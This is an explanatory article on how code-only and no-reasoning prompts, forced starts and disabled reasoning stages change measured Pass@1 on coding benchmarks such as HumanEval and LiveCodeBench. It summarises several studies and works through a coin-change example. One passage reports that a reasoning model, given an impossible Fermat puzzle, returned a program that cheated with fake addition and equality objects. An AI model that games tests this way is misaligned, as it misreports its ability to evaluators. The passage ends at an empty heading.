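# How evaluation prompts that forbid step-by-step reasoning change measured code-generation ability

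## What does a prompt forbid when it says "provide only code"?

A code-generation benchmark measures how well a language model writes programs. It consists of a set of programming problems with tests, and a harness, which is the software that sends each problem to the model, extracts the program from the reply and runs the tests. The result is usually one percentage. It depends partly on choices that the problems do not fix, such as the wording of the prompt, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model. Many benchmarks use prompts that require the model to return only code, and some prompts also forbid it to reason at all.

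Language models often do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps. Forbidding those steps could lower a score with no change in the model, though in some settings it raises the score. The size of the effect depends on what the instruction forbids, and "only code" forbids less than it seems to.

### One problem, from prompt to score

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021, includes one named has_close_elements. The model gets a function header and a short description. The function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is False. For the list 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, it is True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart.

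A harness often builds the input from two messages: a system prompt, which sets rules for every problem, and a user prompt, which contains the problem itself. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) compared five system prompts on Python and Java tasks, and all five prompts open with "You are a highly skilled code generator." The user prompt template in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) gives the function header, then the tests that the code should satisfy, then the line "Return only the implementation code, no tests or explanations".

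The model continues this text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just written. Generation stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the harness allows for one answer. A reply that obeys the instruction could be as short as this:

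```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]))
```

The program sorts the list and compares only neighbours, because the closest two numbers are always adjacent after sorting.

Many replies contain more than the function. If a paragraph of English precedes it, Python rejects the whole reply as a syntax error, so the harness has to extract the program, and harnesses do this differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, take the last code block and allow no repair. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how models learn unfamiliar programming interfaces, deletes any reasoning trace and picks the longest block that parses as Python. It then tries several fallbacks and counts a reply with no extractable code as empty. These rules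 can give different results for the same reply. If a model writes the function in one block and a two-line usage example in the next, the harness runs the example and fails the model under the last-block rule, but runs the function under the longest-block rule.

A harness can also extract code reliably without banning prose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot in which models wrote tests rather than solutions. Its fixed prompt required the model to print a marker line before and after the code, so any explanation outside the markers doesn't interfere with extraction. Entrants also had to submit the prompt, the raw output and the cleaned code as separate fields, which lets a reader see whether the model or the extraction failed.

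Finally the harness runs the program. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. For N problems,

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{program } i \text{ passes all its tests}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On HumanEval one problem is therefore worth about 0.6 percentage points. The formula contains only the extracted program. Whether the model wrote three lines or ten thousand tokens of deliberation before it leaves no trace in the number.

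### Where a model can reason

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it as a prompting technique in 2022, and "think step by step" has since become the standard way to prompt for it. It can work because each token depends on all the text before it, including any plan the model has already written. For has_close_elements, writing "sort first, then compare neighbours" would make the model more likely to produce the program above.

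Models differ in where they put step-by-step reasoning. A base model has only learned to continue documents. Developers train an instruction-tuned model further on requests paired with good replies. They include worked explanations in that training, so many of these models explain themselves without being asked. Visible reasoning is reasoning that appears in the answer itself, as prose, a plan or code comments.

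A reasoning model adds a separate place. Before the visible answer it produces a reasoning stage, a stretch of text between special markers that many products hide from the user. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) writes the process as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(c, s \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\cdot P(c \mid x, s)$$

The model first produces the reasoning s from the problem x alone, then the code c from x and s together. The code depends on s even if the user never sees s and the harness deletes it before running the tests. Reasoning also uses up tokens. In *NovelAPIBench*, most models get 2,048 tokens per answer, but one reasoning model gets 8,192 to leave room for its trace.

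Some models, such as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, can run with or without the reasoning stage. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older Alibaba family for programming, has no such stage, so anything it writes before the code is visible.

### Four controls that look alike

People use phrases such as "without reasoning" for at least four interventions that act on different parts of the output: a code-only prompt, a no-reasoning instruction, a forced start, and a reasoning setting turned off.

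A code-only prompt governs the visible answer. It rules out the plan in prose before the program and the commentary after it, and it does not touch the reasoning stage. One public test put 250 hard Python puzzles to about 80 open-weight models with the line "Respond only in code with a correct, efficient implementation of the function." One puzzle amounted to finding a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which cannot exist. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, spent thousands of tokens trying exponents from 3 to 7, noted that the theorem stands in the way, and then returned a program. (The program cheated, with objects whose addition and equality were fake. But it was code.)

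A prompt that says "provide only code" still lets a model plan in its visible answer, because the model can write the plan in comments at the top of the function. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in obscure programming languages, forbids such comments with the instruction "No explanations, no comments, no markdown". The model can still use helper functions and intermediate variables, which convey some of what a plan would.

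What a prompt forbids can depend on the model that receives it. One of Cheng and Mastropaolo's system prompts tells the model to think step by step before writing code and to "keep this reasoning private". GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models in their study, can do this in its reasoning stage. The others, from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, have no such stage, so they can keep their reasoning private only by not writing any.

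A reasoning setting is the switch, effort level or token budget that controls the reasoning stage. Turning it off removes that stage but doesn't restrict what the model writes in its visible answer. Wang and colleagues disabled thinking in every model that offers the option, but asked only that the code come in a code block, so a model could still explain first. Some models have no "off" setting. The lowest level for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, for example, is "minimal".

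In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning moves into the answer once the thinking stage is removed. They ran six models on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had a judge model decide whether the text before each final answer contained a real inferential step. With thinking off, most models gave a bare answer to 80 to 100 percent of the yes/no questions. There were almost no bare answers to the open-ended questions, which were mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, showed explicit inference in 99.9 percent of its open-ended replies. The kind of answer required mattered even when the question stayed the same. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer in 62.5 percent of cases when it had to confirm or reject a proposed number, in 10.5 percent when it had to choose among options, and never when it had to produce the number itself.

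Lei and colleagues did not test coding tasks. But writing a program is open-ended, so their pattern suggests that models will still write explanations in coding benchmarks when the reasoning stage is switched off. Their percentages do not apply to coding, because a boxed number has almost no room for intermediate steps, while a program does.

A no-reasoning instruction applies to the model's reasoning process itself. Researchers at the Wharton business school tested eight models, three of them reasoning models, on PhD-level science questions, and used "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking" as one condition. *DynamicMind* (2025), which uses the system prompt to switch a model between fast and slow modes, includes the line "No reasoning or explanations allowed" in its fast mode. Neither prompt was written for a coding benchmark. The exact sentence "do not think step by step"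 has no known documented use in a coding harness, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't been used, because many prompts are in repositories that ordinary search engines cover poorly.

A no-reasoning instruction aims to forbid more than a code-only prompt does, but its effect is less certain because it depends on the model complying. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, reports that reasoning models may frequently reason even when explicitly told to skip to the answer. With thinking already off, Lei and colleagues added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." On the open-ended questions, the share of replies with visible inference fell from 99.7 to 62 percent. Mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled.

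In a forced start, the harness writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, so it does not rely on compliance in the same way as an instruction. Lei and colleagues began the answer with "The answer is" and an open box. Across four models, mean accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8 percent with thinking off and no prefix to 32.8 percent with the prefix. The prefix blocks visible text before the answer, but some models reasoned inside the box, some reasoned after it, and some then gave a revised answer, which the scoring ignored.

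For code, the equivalent is an answer that already begins with an opening line and a code fence. The coding prompt in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) ends with a sentence that starts "Below is a Python script with a self-contained function". If a harness puts that sentence at the end of the user's message, it is a hint. If the harness puts it at the start of the model's reply, the model is unlikely to continue with a plan in prose, and adding an open code fence after it would leave little room for anything but code.

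Older benchmarks get the same result through format alone. A HumanEval record contains a function header with a description and examples, and its solution field holds only the missing function body. For the string-length problem reproduced in *PythonSaga* (2024), that body is "return len(string)". A base model that continues from the header goes straight into the body. It may still include an explanation, but the only natural place for one is a comment.

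A forced start can also skip the reasoning stage. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) prints a template in which the model's turn opens with a finished reasoning block that contains one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then goes straight to its visible answer. Some reasoning settings work in much the same way, by inserting an empty block. The user message in the paper's template still reads "Please reason step by step", which does not conflict with skipping the stage because the model can reason in its visible answer.

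### Two choices, four conditions

For coding benchmarks, the main questions are whether the reasoning stage is on and whether the visible answer may contain anything besides code. The four combinations differ in what text can come before the code. As before, x is the problem and s is the reasoning stage; v is visible reasoning.

| | Free answer | Code-only answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning stage on** | Full reasoning: code follows x, s and v | Stage-only reasoning: code follows x and s |
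| **Reasoning stage off or absent** | Visible-only reasoning: code follows x and v | Bare code: code follows x alone |

The cells describe what a set-up permits. A model with a free answer may still go straight to the code, and a model under a code-only prompt may still write prose or put its plan in comments. A model without a reasoning stage can only be in the lower row. The bare-code cell is the only one where the model has no room to work anything out before the first line of the program, apart from whatever the network computes internally for each token.

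A no-reasoning instruction is meant to produce bare code, but the cell a reply falls into depends on the model's settings and how fully the model complies. A forced start can be assigned a cell once its position is known. At the beginning of the visible answer, it pushes the reply towards the right-hand column, and in the reasoning block it puts the reply in the lower row.

### Wordings in use

Public prompts range from forbidding visible reasoning to requiring it. BigCode Arena, a site where people compare programs from different models, requires it in its system prompt for Python tasks. The model is "NOT allowed to start directly with a code block" and must "ALWAYS think carefully step-by-step" before writing code. It must also explain the solution clearly in its reply. The prompts for JavaScript, HTML, React and several other web and Python frameworks also forbid starting with code, but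 those for C, C++, Java, Go and Rust do not.

The general prompt in the same file is less coherent. Near the top it has "Feel free to ask questions or explain your reasoning", and later "DO NOT EXPLAIN THE CODE, JUST PROVIDE THE CODE BLOCK". A model could follow both instructions by reasoning first and then giving the code without explaining it, or it could take the second to mean that it should output only code. Models probably differ in which they do, and the wording alone is not enough to classify the set-up as allowing or forbidding reasoning.

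The HumanEval prompt in *MASPO* (2026), a method for tuning the prompts of teams of models, falls between the extremes. It requires a numbered plan covering the goal, the examples, the algorithm and the edge cases, then bans comments and docstrings in the code. The model therefore reasons visibly before it writes the code, even though the ban makes the prompt look strict. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) permits visible reasoning without requiring it: "You may start by outlining your thought process."

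*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses direct prompting, which neither requests nor forbids reasoning, for LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The prompt asks for a correct Python program between code delimiters. The study's mathematics prompt adds "Please reason step by step", so its coding and mathematics scores come from different kinds of prompt, though both let the model answer freely.

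The test of about 80 models, which used the prompt "Respond only in code", is at the code-only end. It gave the same prompt to reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model families. The reasoning versions fall in the stage-only cell and the non-reasoning versions in the bare-code cell, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of the reasoning stage and any other differences between the versions, not the effect of the instruction.

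## How can suppressing written reasoning change the program a model writes?

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the left-to-right generation of a program as a product of probabilities, one for each token. If X is the problem, Y the program and y_t its t-th token, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens already written. If the model first writes some reasoning C, every factor also depends on C:

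$$P(Y \mid X, C) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid X, C, y_{<t})$$

When a model writes a plan before its code, the plan changes the probabilities of every line that follows, from the first to the last. Writing the plan also lets the model do more computation before it starts the code. A prompt that forbids the plan removes both effects.

### How one line can settle the algorithm

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of coin values and an amount, and returns the smallest number of coins that make up the amount. A familiar method is to keep taking the largest coin that is no larger than the amount left. This works for coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, but with coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1) when two would do (3 + 3).

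A model that has to start with code might sort the coins first:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    coins = sorted(coins, reverse=True)
    count = 0
    for c in coins:
        count += amount // c
        amount %= c
    return count if amount == 0 else -1
```

A correct program could also start by sorting the coins in descending order. But code for this task that starts this way usually takes the largest coin first, so once a model has written the sort, it is much more likely to write that loop. The finished program passes every test with ordinary coins but returns 3 instead of 2 for the example above.

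A model that may plan could write one sentence first: "Largest-first gives 4 + 1 + 1 for 6, but 3 + 3 is shorter, so find the best count for every smaller amount." After that sentence, the likely first line sets up a table:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    best = [0] + [float("inf")] * amount
    for a in range(1, amount + 1):
        for c in coins:
            if c <= a:
                best[a] = min(best[a], best[a - c] + 1)
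    return best[amount] if best[amount] < float("inf") else -1
```

In a hypothetical example, a model opens with the sort 60 percent of the time and with the table 40 percent. It writes a correct program 5 percent of the time after the sort and 90 percent of the time after the table, so its pass rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 39 percent. If a good plan raises the share of table openings to 95 percent, the pass rate rises to about 86 percent, though the model is no better at finishing either program. If a plan to work largest-first raises the share of sort openings to 95 percent, the pass rate falls to about 9 percent.

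An ordinary language model can't delete what it has written. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternatives to left-to-right code models, describes an early mistake, such as a badly chosen data structure, as a "poisoned" context that all later tokens have to build on. The survey slightly overstates the problem by treating such an error as beyond correction, since a model can define the same function again further down and Python will use the later definition. But when the answer must contain only code, this leaves a wrong function in the file, whereas a correction in prose takes only a few words.

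This problem is specific to models that write a program in order. DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over several passes, so it can fill in a program in any order and does not have to decide the first line first. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) traced one of its programs and found that the function name and code delimiters appeared first, then the core loop, and then the variables and comments above the loop.

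When a model writes code from left to right, the difficult choices tend to come at particular places. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) measures the model's uncertainty at the first token of each new line, after any indentation, and has the model reason only where that uncertainty is high. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* lets a model pause to reason in the middle of its code, and its trained models learned to pause where the next token was most uncertain.

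*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that models working on HumanEval settled on an approach within the first 10 to 20 percent of their chain of thought, and that later text sometimes introduced bugs into a correct solution. On short problems like these, a sentence or two of planning may largely determine the approach.

### What extra tokens let a transformer compute

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers and process all positions in parallel within each layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive steps the model can compute before the next token, however hard the problem is. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass through the layers, which can start from an intermediate result.

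In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's expressive power grows with the number of intermediate tokens it writes before its answer.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that fit a shallow parallel circuit (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most slightly more, namely problems that need very little memory |
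| About n | Also everything a finite-state machine can do, such as reading a string symbol by symbol while updating a state |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can provably imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens that record the machine's work. For example, a transformer that answers immediately cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network, but it can if it first writes about n² intermediate tokens.

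These theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, and the negative ones depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures about complexity classes. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the later work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and still describe connecting the theory to real trained models as a central challenge.

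The theorems also concern a transformer that computes an answer itself, whereas a coding model writes a program to compute it. Without intermediate tokens, a model may be unable to trace a path through a large network, but it can reproduce a standard search algorithm from memory and the Python interpreter can run it. The lack of intermediate tokens matters when the model has to work something out before it can write the program, such as whether a largest-first rule works on a small example or what closed formula gives a count.

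A code-only answer still contains intermediate tokens. The model reads back each line of code it writes, so later lines can build on all the earlier ones. But the first lines often determine the algorithm, and the model writes them with only the problem to work from.

Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where a logarithmic number of reasoning tokens helps. Their result is about how the number of tokens grows with input size, so it doesn't settle what one particular sentence can do. But it suggests that when a very short plan helps, it does so mainly by steering what the model writes next.

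### Why a plan can help without adding information

Jin and colleagues use a quantity from information theory, conditional mutual information, to describe what reasoning contributes:

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

As before, X is the problem, C is the reasoning, and Y is the code. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of entropy. H(Y|X) is a reader's uncertainty about the code after seeing only the problem, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty left after also seeing the reasoning. The difference is how much the reasoning reveals about the code, on average.

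This mutual information measures how much the program depends on the plan, not how good the program is. Suppose half of a model's plans for the coin problem choose largest-first, half choose the table, and the program always follows the plan. If we count only the choice of approach, H(Y|X) is one bit and H(Y|X,C) is zero, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two options, even though half the programs are wrong.

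The difference H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C) also cannot be negative. One confusing plan can leave a reader less certain, but averaged over all plans, extra knowledge never increases uncertainty, because an ideal reader can ignore it. Jin and colleagues found that asking models to think "step by step" lowered average scores in their Python tests. They explain the drop by saying that poor reasoning can increase H(Y|X,C) rather than reduce it, but this is wrong because poor reasoning cannot raise H(Y|X,C) above H(Y|X).

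The harm has to come from how the model uses the reasoning. Take Y to be the correct program, p the true probabilities and q the model's. The model's average loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X, C)] = H(Y \mid X, C) + \mathbb{E}[D(p \,\|\, q)]$$

The entropy term would remain even for an ideal reader. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it has no upper limit. If a model relies too heavily on a bad plan, this penalty can grow by more than any information the plan supplies.

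The model can also misuse sound reasoning. Jin and colleagues gave small and large models of the same family identical plans written by GPT-5-Mini. On a HumanEval problem about multiplying fractions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added a simplification that called Python's math.gcd but never imported math, so the program crashed. The 7B version wrote plainer code, included the import, and passed. In 174 cases only one model of a pair passed, and Jin and colleagues attribute 37 of these to a mismatch between the reasoning and the code. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) describes the same risk more generally, saying that each written step is a further commitment and that a small deviation in it can carry over into the program.

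A plan that a model writes for itself adds no new information about the correct program. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, proves for that setting that a chain of thought generated by a fixed model from the input and independent randomness has zero conditional mutual information with an outside truth. The same argument applies to code, and also to a plan from a stronger model, provided that model has seen only the problem.

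Yet good plans do help. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation by counting only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. A reader with unlimited power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but for anyone else, decryption creates usable information. The wording of the coin problem likewise implies that largest-first fails on coins of 1, 3 and 4, but someone has to work through the case before that fact can influence the next token. A code-only prompt keeps all the information about the problem but removes the room to write out such results.

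### What a code-only prompt leaves in place

If the prompt allows comments, the model can fit the whole argument against a largest-first algorithm into one comment above the first line of the function. If the prompt bans comments, names and helper functions still carry some of the reasoning. A name such as best_count_by_amount records what the list holds, which the model can use when writing later lines, and a helper function lets the model finish one part before starting the rest. It can also help to write the data setup and simplest cases before the difficult loop, or a slow but obvious version before a faster one.

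These devices record decisions well but rejected ideas poorly. In the coin example, the useful part of the plan was rejecting the idea of sorting the coins, which looked attractive but failed on an amount of 6. A name can show that the program uses a table of best counts, but it can hardly explain why sorting was rejected.

### Comments supplied, requested and forbidden

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used LiveCodeBench to test how writing comments affects a model's own code. They first compared 88 models and found no link between the amount of commenting and Pass@1. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 81 percent, though comments made up 0.1 percent of one model's output tokens and 71.4 percent of the other's. Many of the highest scorers are reasoning models, which can choose an algorithm before writing the visible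 answer, so this comparison is weak evidence about models that don't reason beforehand.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, three strong models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) solved each problem and put 5 to 15 lines of comments at the top of their programs. The researchers kept only those comments and placed them at the start of the answers of four weaker models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B). Each weaker model then continued with the code from this forced start, which contained a plan.

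Comments from solutions that had passed the tests raised the weaker models' Pass@1 by an average of 17.2 percentage points across 12 pairings of strong and weak models. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. The benefit therefore doesn't come from extra tokens before the code or from text that merely looks like a comment.

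Comments from failed solutions made no reliable difference, but this is weak evidence because the weaker models could solve hardly any of those problems. A cleaner test used only problems with correct comments and had a model falsify one central step, which changed about 23 percent of the lines. Qwen3-8B scored 53.6 percent with no supplied comments, 70.8 percent with the correct ones and 48.2 percent with the falsified ones. The false step also removed most or all of the gain from correct comments for the other three models.

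One LiveCodeBench problem illustrates this steering. Someone has typed a word and may have held down one key too long, at most once. The program must count the words they could have meant. For "abbcccc" the answer is 5: the word as typed, one with a single b, and three with fewer c's. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of equal letters. This gives 8, which would be right if the typist could have held down several keys too long. With Gemini's comments, it added the possibilities and passed.

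When Pan and colleagues shuffled the lines of the correct comments, the weaker models kept about two thirds of the gain. It seems that most lines work as separate hints and that their logical order matters less. This is more consistent with the comments steering the weaker models than with the comments helping them compute, as expected here, since the stronger model had already done the computation.

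The second experiment tested whether models could get the same benefit from comments they wrote themselves. It covered 14 models, each given the standard LiveCodeBench prompt and nine versions of it that added different comment policies. The policies included sparse comments, dense comments, comments explaining what the code does or why, a block of reasoning at the top, and no comments at all. Of the 126 changes from the standard prompt, 38 were statistically significant, and these included both gains and losses. Asking for the reasoning block raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 13.7, though truncation may explain some of that drop, since the output cap was 4,096 tokens.

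Among the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B gained significantly from any policy. Dense comments added 4.4 points, compared with an average of 18.1 from comments by stronger models. Two more elaborate set-ups, an explicit planning prompt and a separate planning call, changed the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B by between −0.6 and +1.9 points, and none of these changes was significant. A plan written because the prompt asked for it can still be wrong. The standard prompt also allowed explanations before the code, so these results compare requested planning with whatever planning the models did anyway, and don't show what happens when models don't plan.

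The policy that banned comments comes closer to that question. It began "Output only the final code, with all comments removed". Four of the 14 models lost significantly, and all four were among the six heaviest commenters:

| Model | Comments as share of output tokens, standard prompt | Pass@1, standard prompt | Pass@1, comments banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 58.6% | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
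| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.7% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |

Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash, the two comment-heavy models whose scores fell little or not at all, only partly followed the ban. Comments still made up about a quarter of their output, compared with less than 10 percent for the other 12 models. The eight models that wrote fewer comments to begin with showed no significant change in score. Shorter output doesn't seem to explain the lower scores, because Mistral-Small-2603 produced 43 percent fewer code tokens without a significant change in its score.

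Pan and colleagues conclude that models that write many comments depend on them. That is the most natural reading, but the ban also covered "any explanatory text", so the missing prose could explain part of the loss. The distinction matters little for a benchmark, since a strict code-only prompt removes both comments and prose. Such a prompt can lower one model's score by 14 points and leave another's unchanged, so it can change how models rank.

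### Reasoning in code, in comments, or not at all

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to instruct GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to reason only in executable code, only in comments, in both, or not at all. A fifth condition allowed ordinary chain of thought. The tasks were school math word problems from GSM8K and contest problems from AIME and HMMT, two American math competitions.

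With no token limit, reasoning only in comments matched or beat ordinary chain of thought in most combinations of model and test. On GSM8K, Gemini scored 100 percent with comments and 89 percent with chain of thought. Banning all reasoning, including comments, lowered scores far more. On HMMT, the hardest set, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 then scored only 3 to 10 percent, though Gemini still reached 50. A ban on prose reasoning may therefore have little effect on a model's accuracy unless it also rules out reasoning in comments.

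Su and colleagues then cut the token budget to a fraction of what each condition normally used. Reasoning that had to stop early was sometimes worse than none. At half the budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53 percent of the AIME problems with no reasoning and 17 percent with a shortened chain of thought. At 30 percent of the budget, Gemini still solved 43 percent in the code condition but none in the comments condition. These percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 problems per test, so small differences mean little, but gaps this large are harder to dismiss.

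The figures don't transfer directly to coding benchmarks, and Su and colleagues list coding among the domains they have not tested. In their code condition, an interpreter runs the program and supplies the answer, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. When the program itself is the answer, the model has to choose the algorithm without that help. However, their ban on reasoning lets the model write only a number, which gives it less room than a program would, so the losses on HMMT probably overstate how much a similar ban would lower scores on equally difficult coding problems.

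## How much do these prompts move scores when the model has no reasoning stage?

A model without a reasoning stage can only reason in its visible answer, so a ban on explanation could remove all of its written reasoning. Most experiments compare direct prompting with a prompt that asks for reasoning, although comparing direct prompting with the ban on the same problems would test the ban more directly. In the experiments that ask for reasoning, the change in Pass@1 on HumanEval has ranged from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 29, with both extremes coming from one model family in one study.

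### One comment line, opposite effects

In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) put the comment line "# Think step by step before implementing" before each problem. The direct condition omitted this line but did not forbid reasoning. Their main models were Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. On HumanEval, they also tested larger Qwen versions and the base version of CodeLlama-7B, an older coding model from Meta. The other two benchmarks were MBPP, with 500 short Python tasks, and 381 LiveCodeBench problems from the practice site LeetCode.

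All models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, with output capped at 512 tokens. The study used McNemar's test for significance, which compares results in pairs and counts only the problems a model solved under one prompt but not the other. An asterisk in the table marks a significant change.

| Model | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, with the line | Change | Change on MBPP | Change on LiveCodeBench |
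|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4* | +4.0* | +3.4* |
| Qwen 7B base | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5* | – | – |
| Qwen 14B base | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7* | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B instruct | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2* | −3.6* | −2.6 |
| Qwen 7B instruct | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen 14B instruct | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek 1.3B base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 | −2.2 | – |
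| DeepSeek 1.3B instruct | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B base | 31.1% | 24.4% | −6.7* | – | – |

The same line helped the small Qwen base model and hurt its instruction-tuned version by about as much. The harm had gone by 7B, while the gain for base models grew with size. DeepSeek's scores hardly moved. (A footnote gives the CodeLlama sample as 50 problems, but 31.1 and 24.4 percent correspond to 51 and 40 out of 164.)

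*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) reports HumanEval scores of 65.9, 77.4 and 86.6 percent for the same instruction-tuned Qwen models at 1.5B, 7B and 14B, also with greedy decoding. The two teams' scores for the 7B model differ by almost 7 points, so the rest of the set-up affected that model's score more than the comment line did. At 1.5B, the 15-point loss is far larger than the small difference between the two teams' direct scores.

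### How much of the loss is truncation?

With the comment line, the small instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote 339 tokens per answer on average instead of 227, and more of its answers reached the cap. Ghoshal and colleagues count an answer as truncated if it reaches 512 tokens without a complete code block. All of this model's truncated answers failed, so its score is

$$\text{Pass@1} = (1 - t)\times c$$

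where t is the truncated share and c is the pass rate of the complete answers. The comment line raised t from 1.2 to 9.1 percent and lowered c from 66.7 to 52.3 percent:

$$\text{direct: } (1-0.012)\times 66.7 = 65.9 \qquad \text{with the line: } (1-0.091)\times 52.3 = 47.5$$

The gap is 18.4 points. If only truncation had changed, the score would have been (1 − 0.091) × 66.7, or 60.6 percent, a fall of 5.3 points. The other 13.1 points come from finished answers that failed the tests.

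These figures differ slightly from the headline scores of 64.6 and 49.4 percent. They imply that the model solved 108 problems with the direct prompt and 78 with the line, whereas the headline scores imply 106 and 81. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a separate run to record the token counts could account for it. Ghoshal and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to truncation, or 5 of the headline 15 points. Those 5 points would be a little under 30 percent of the 18-point drop implied by the figures here.

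The calculation assumes that the truncated problems were as easy as the rest. But even if the direct prompt had solved all 15 problems whose answers were truncated with the comment line, truncation would explain only half of the net loss of 30.

The cause of the failures among complete answers is less clear. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that an instruction-tuned model treats the comment as an instruction to reason first, and that the resulting prose interferes with the code. A bad plan in that prose could lead to a wrong program, as in the coin example earlier. The harness could also fail a correct program by running the wrong code block from a longer reply. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

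The paper also uses truncation to explain why the harm disappears in larger models. It reports that 71.7 percent of the 14B model's truncated answers still contained a complete code block, which contradicts its own definition of a truncated answer as one without a complete code block. Avoiding truncation also could not eliminate the loss by itself, since truncation accounts for less than half of the loss at 1.5B. Larger models presumably also write better plans or follow them more reliably.

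The result for DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model supports part of the account. The comment line lengthened its answers from an average of 169 tokens to 171, and its score barely changed. The paper's preferred explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model on replies that contain mostly code, so asking it to think has little effect. Nobody outside the company can confirm this without the training data.

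### Gains that may have little to do with reasoning

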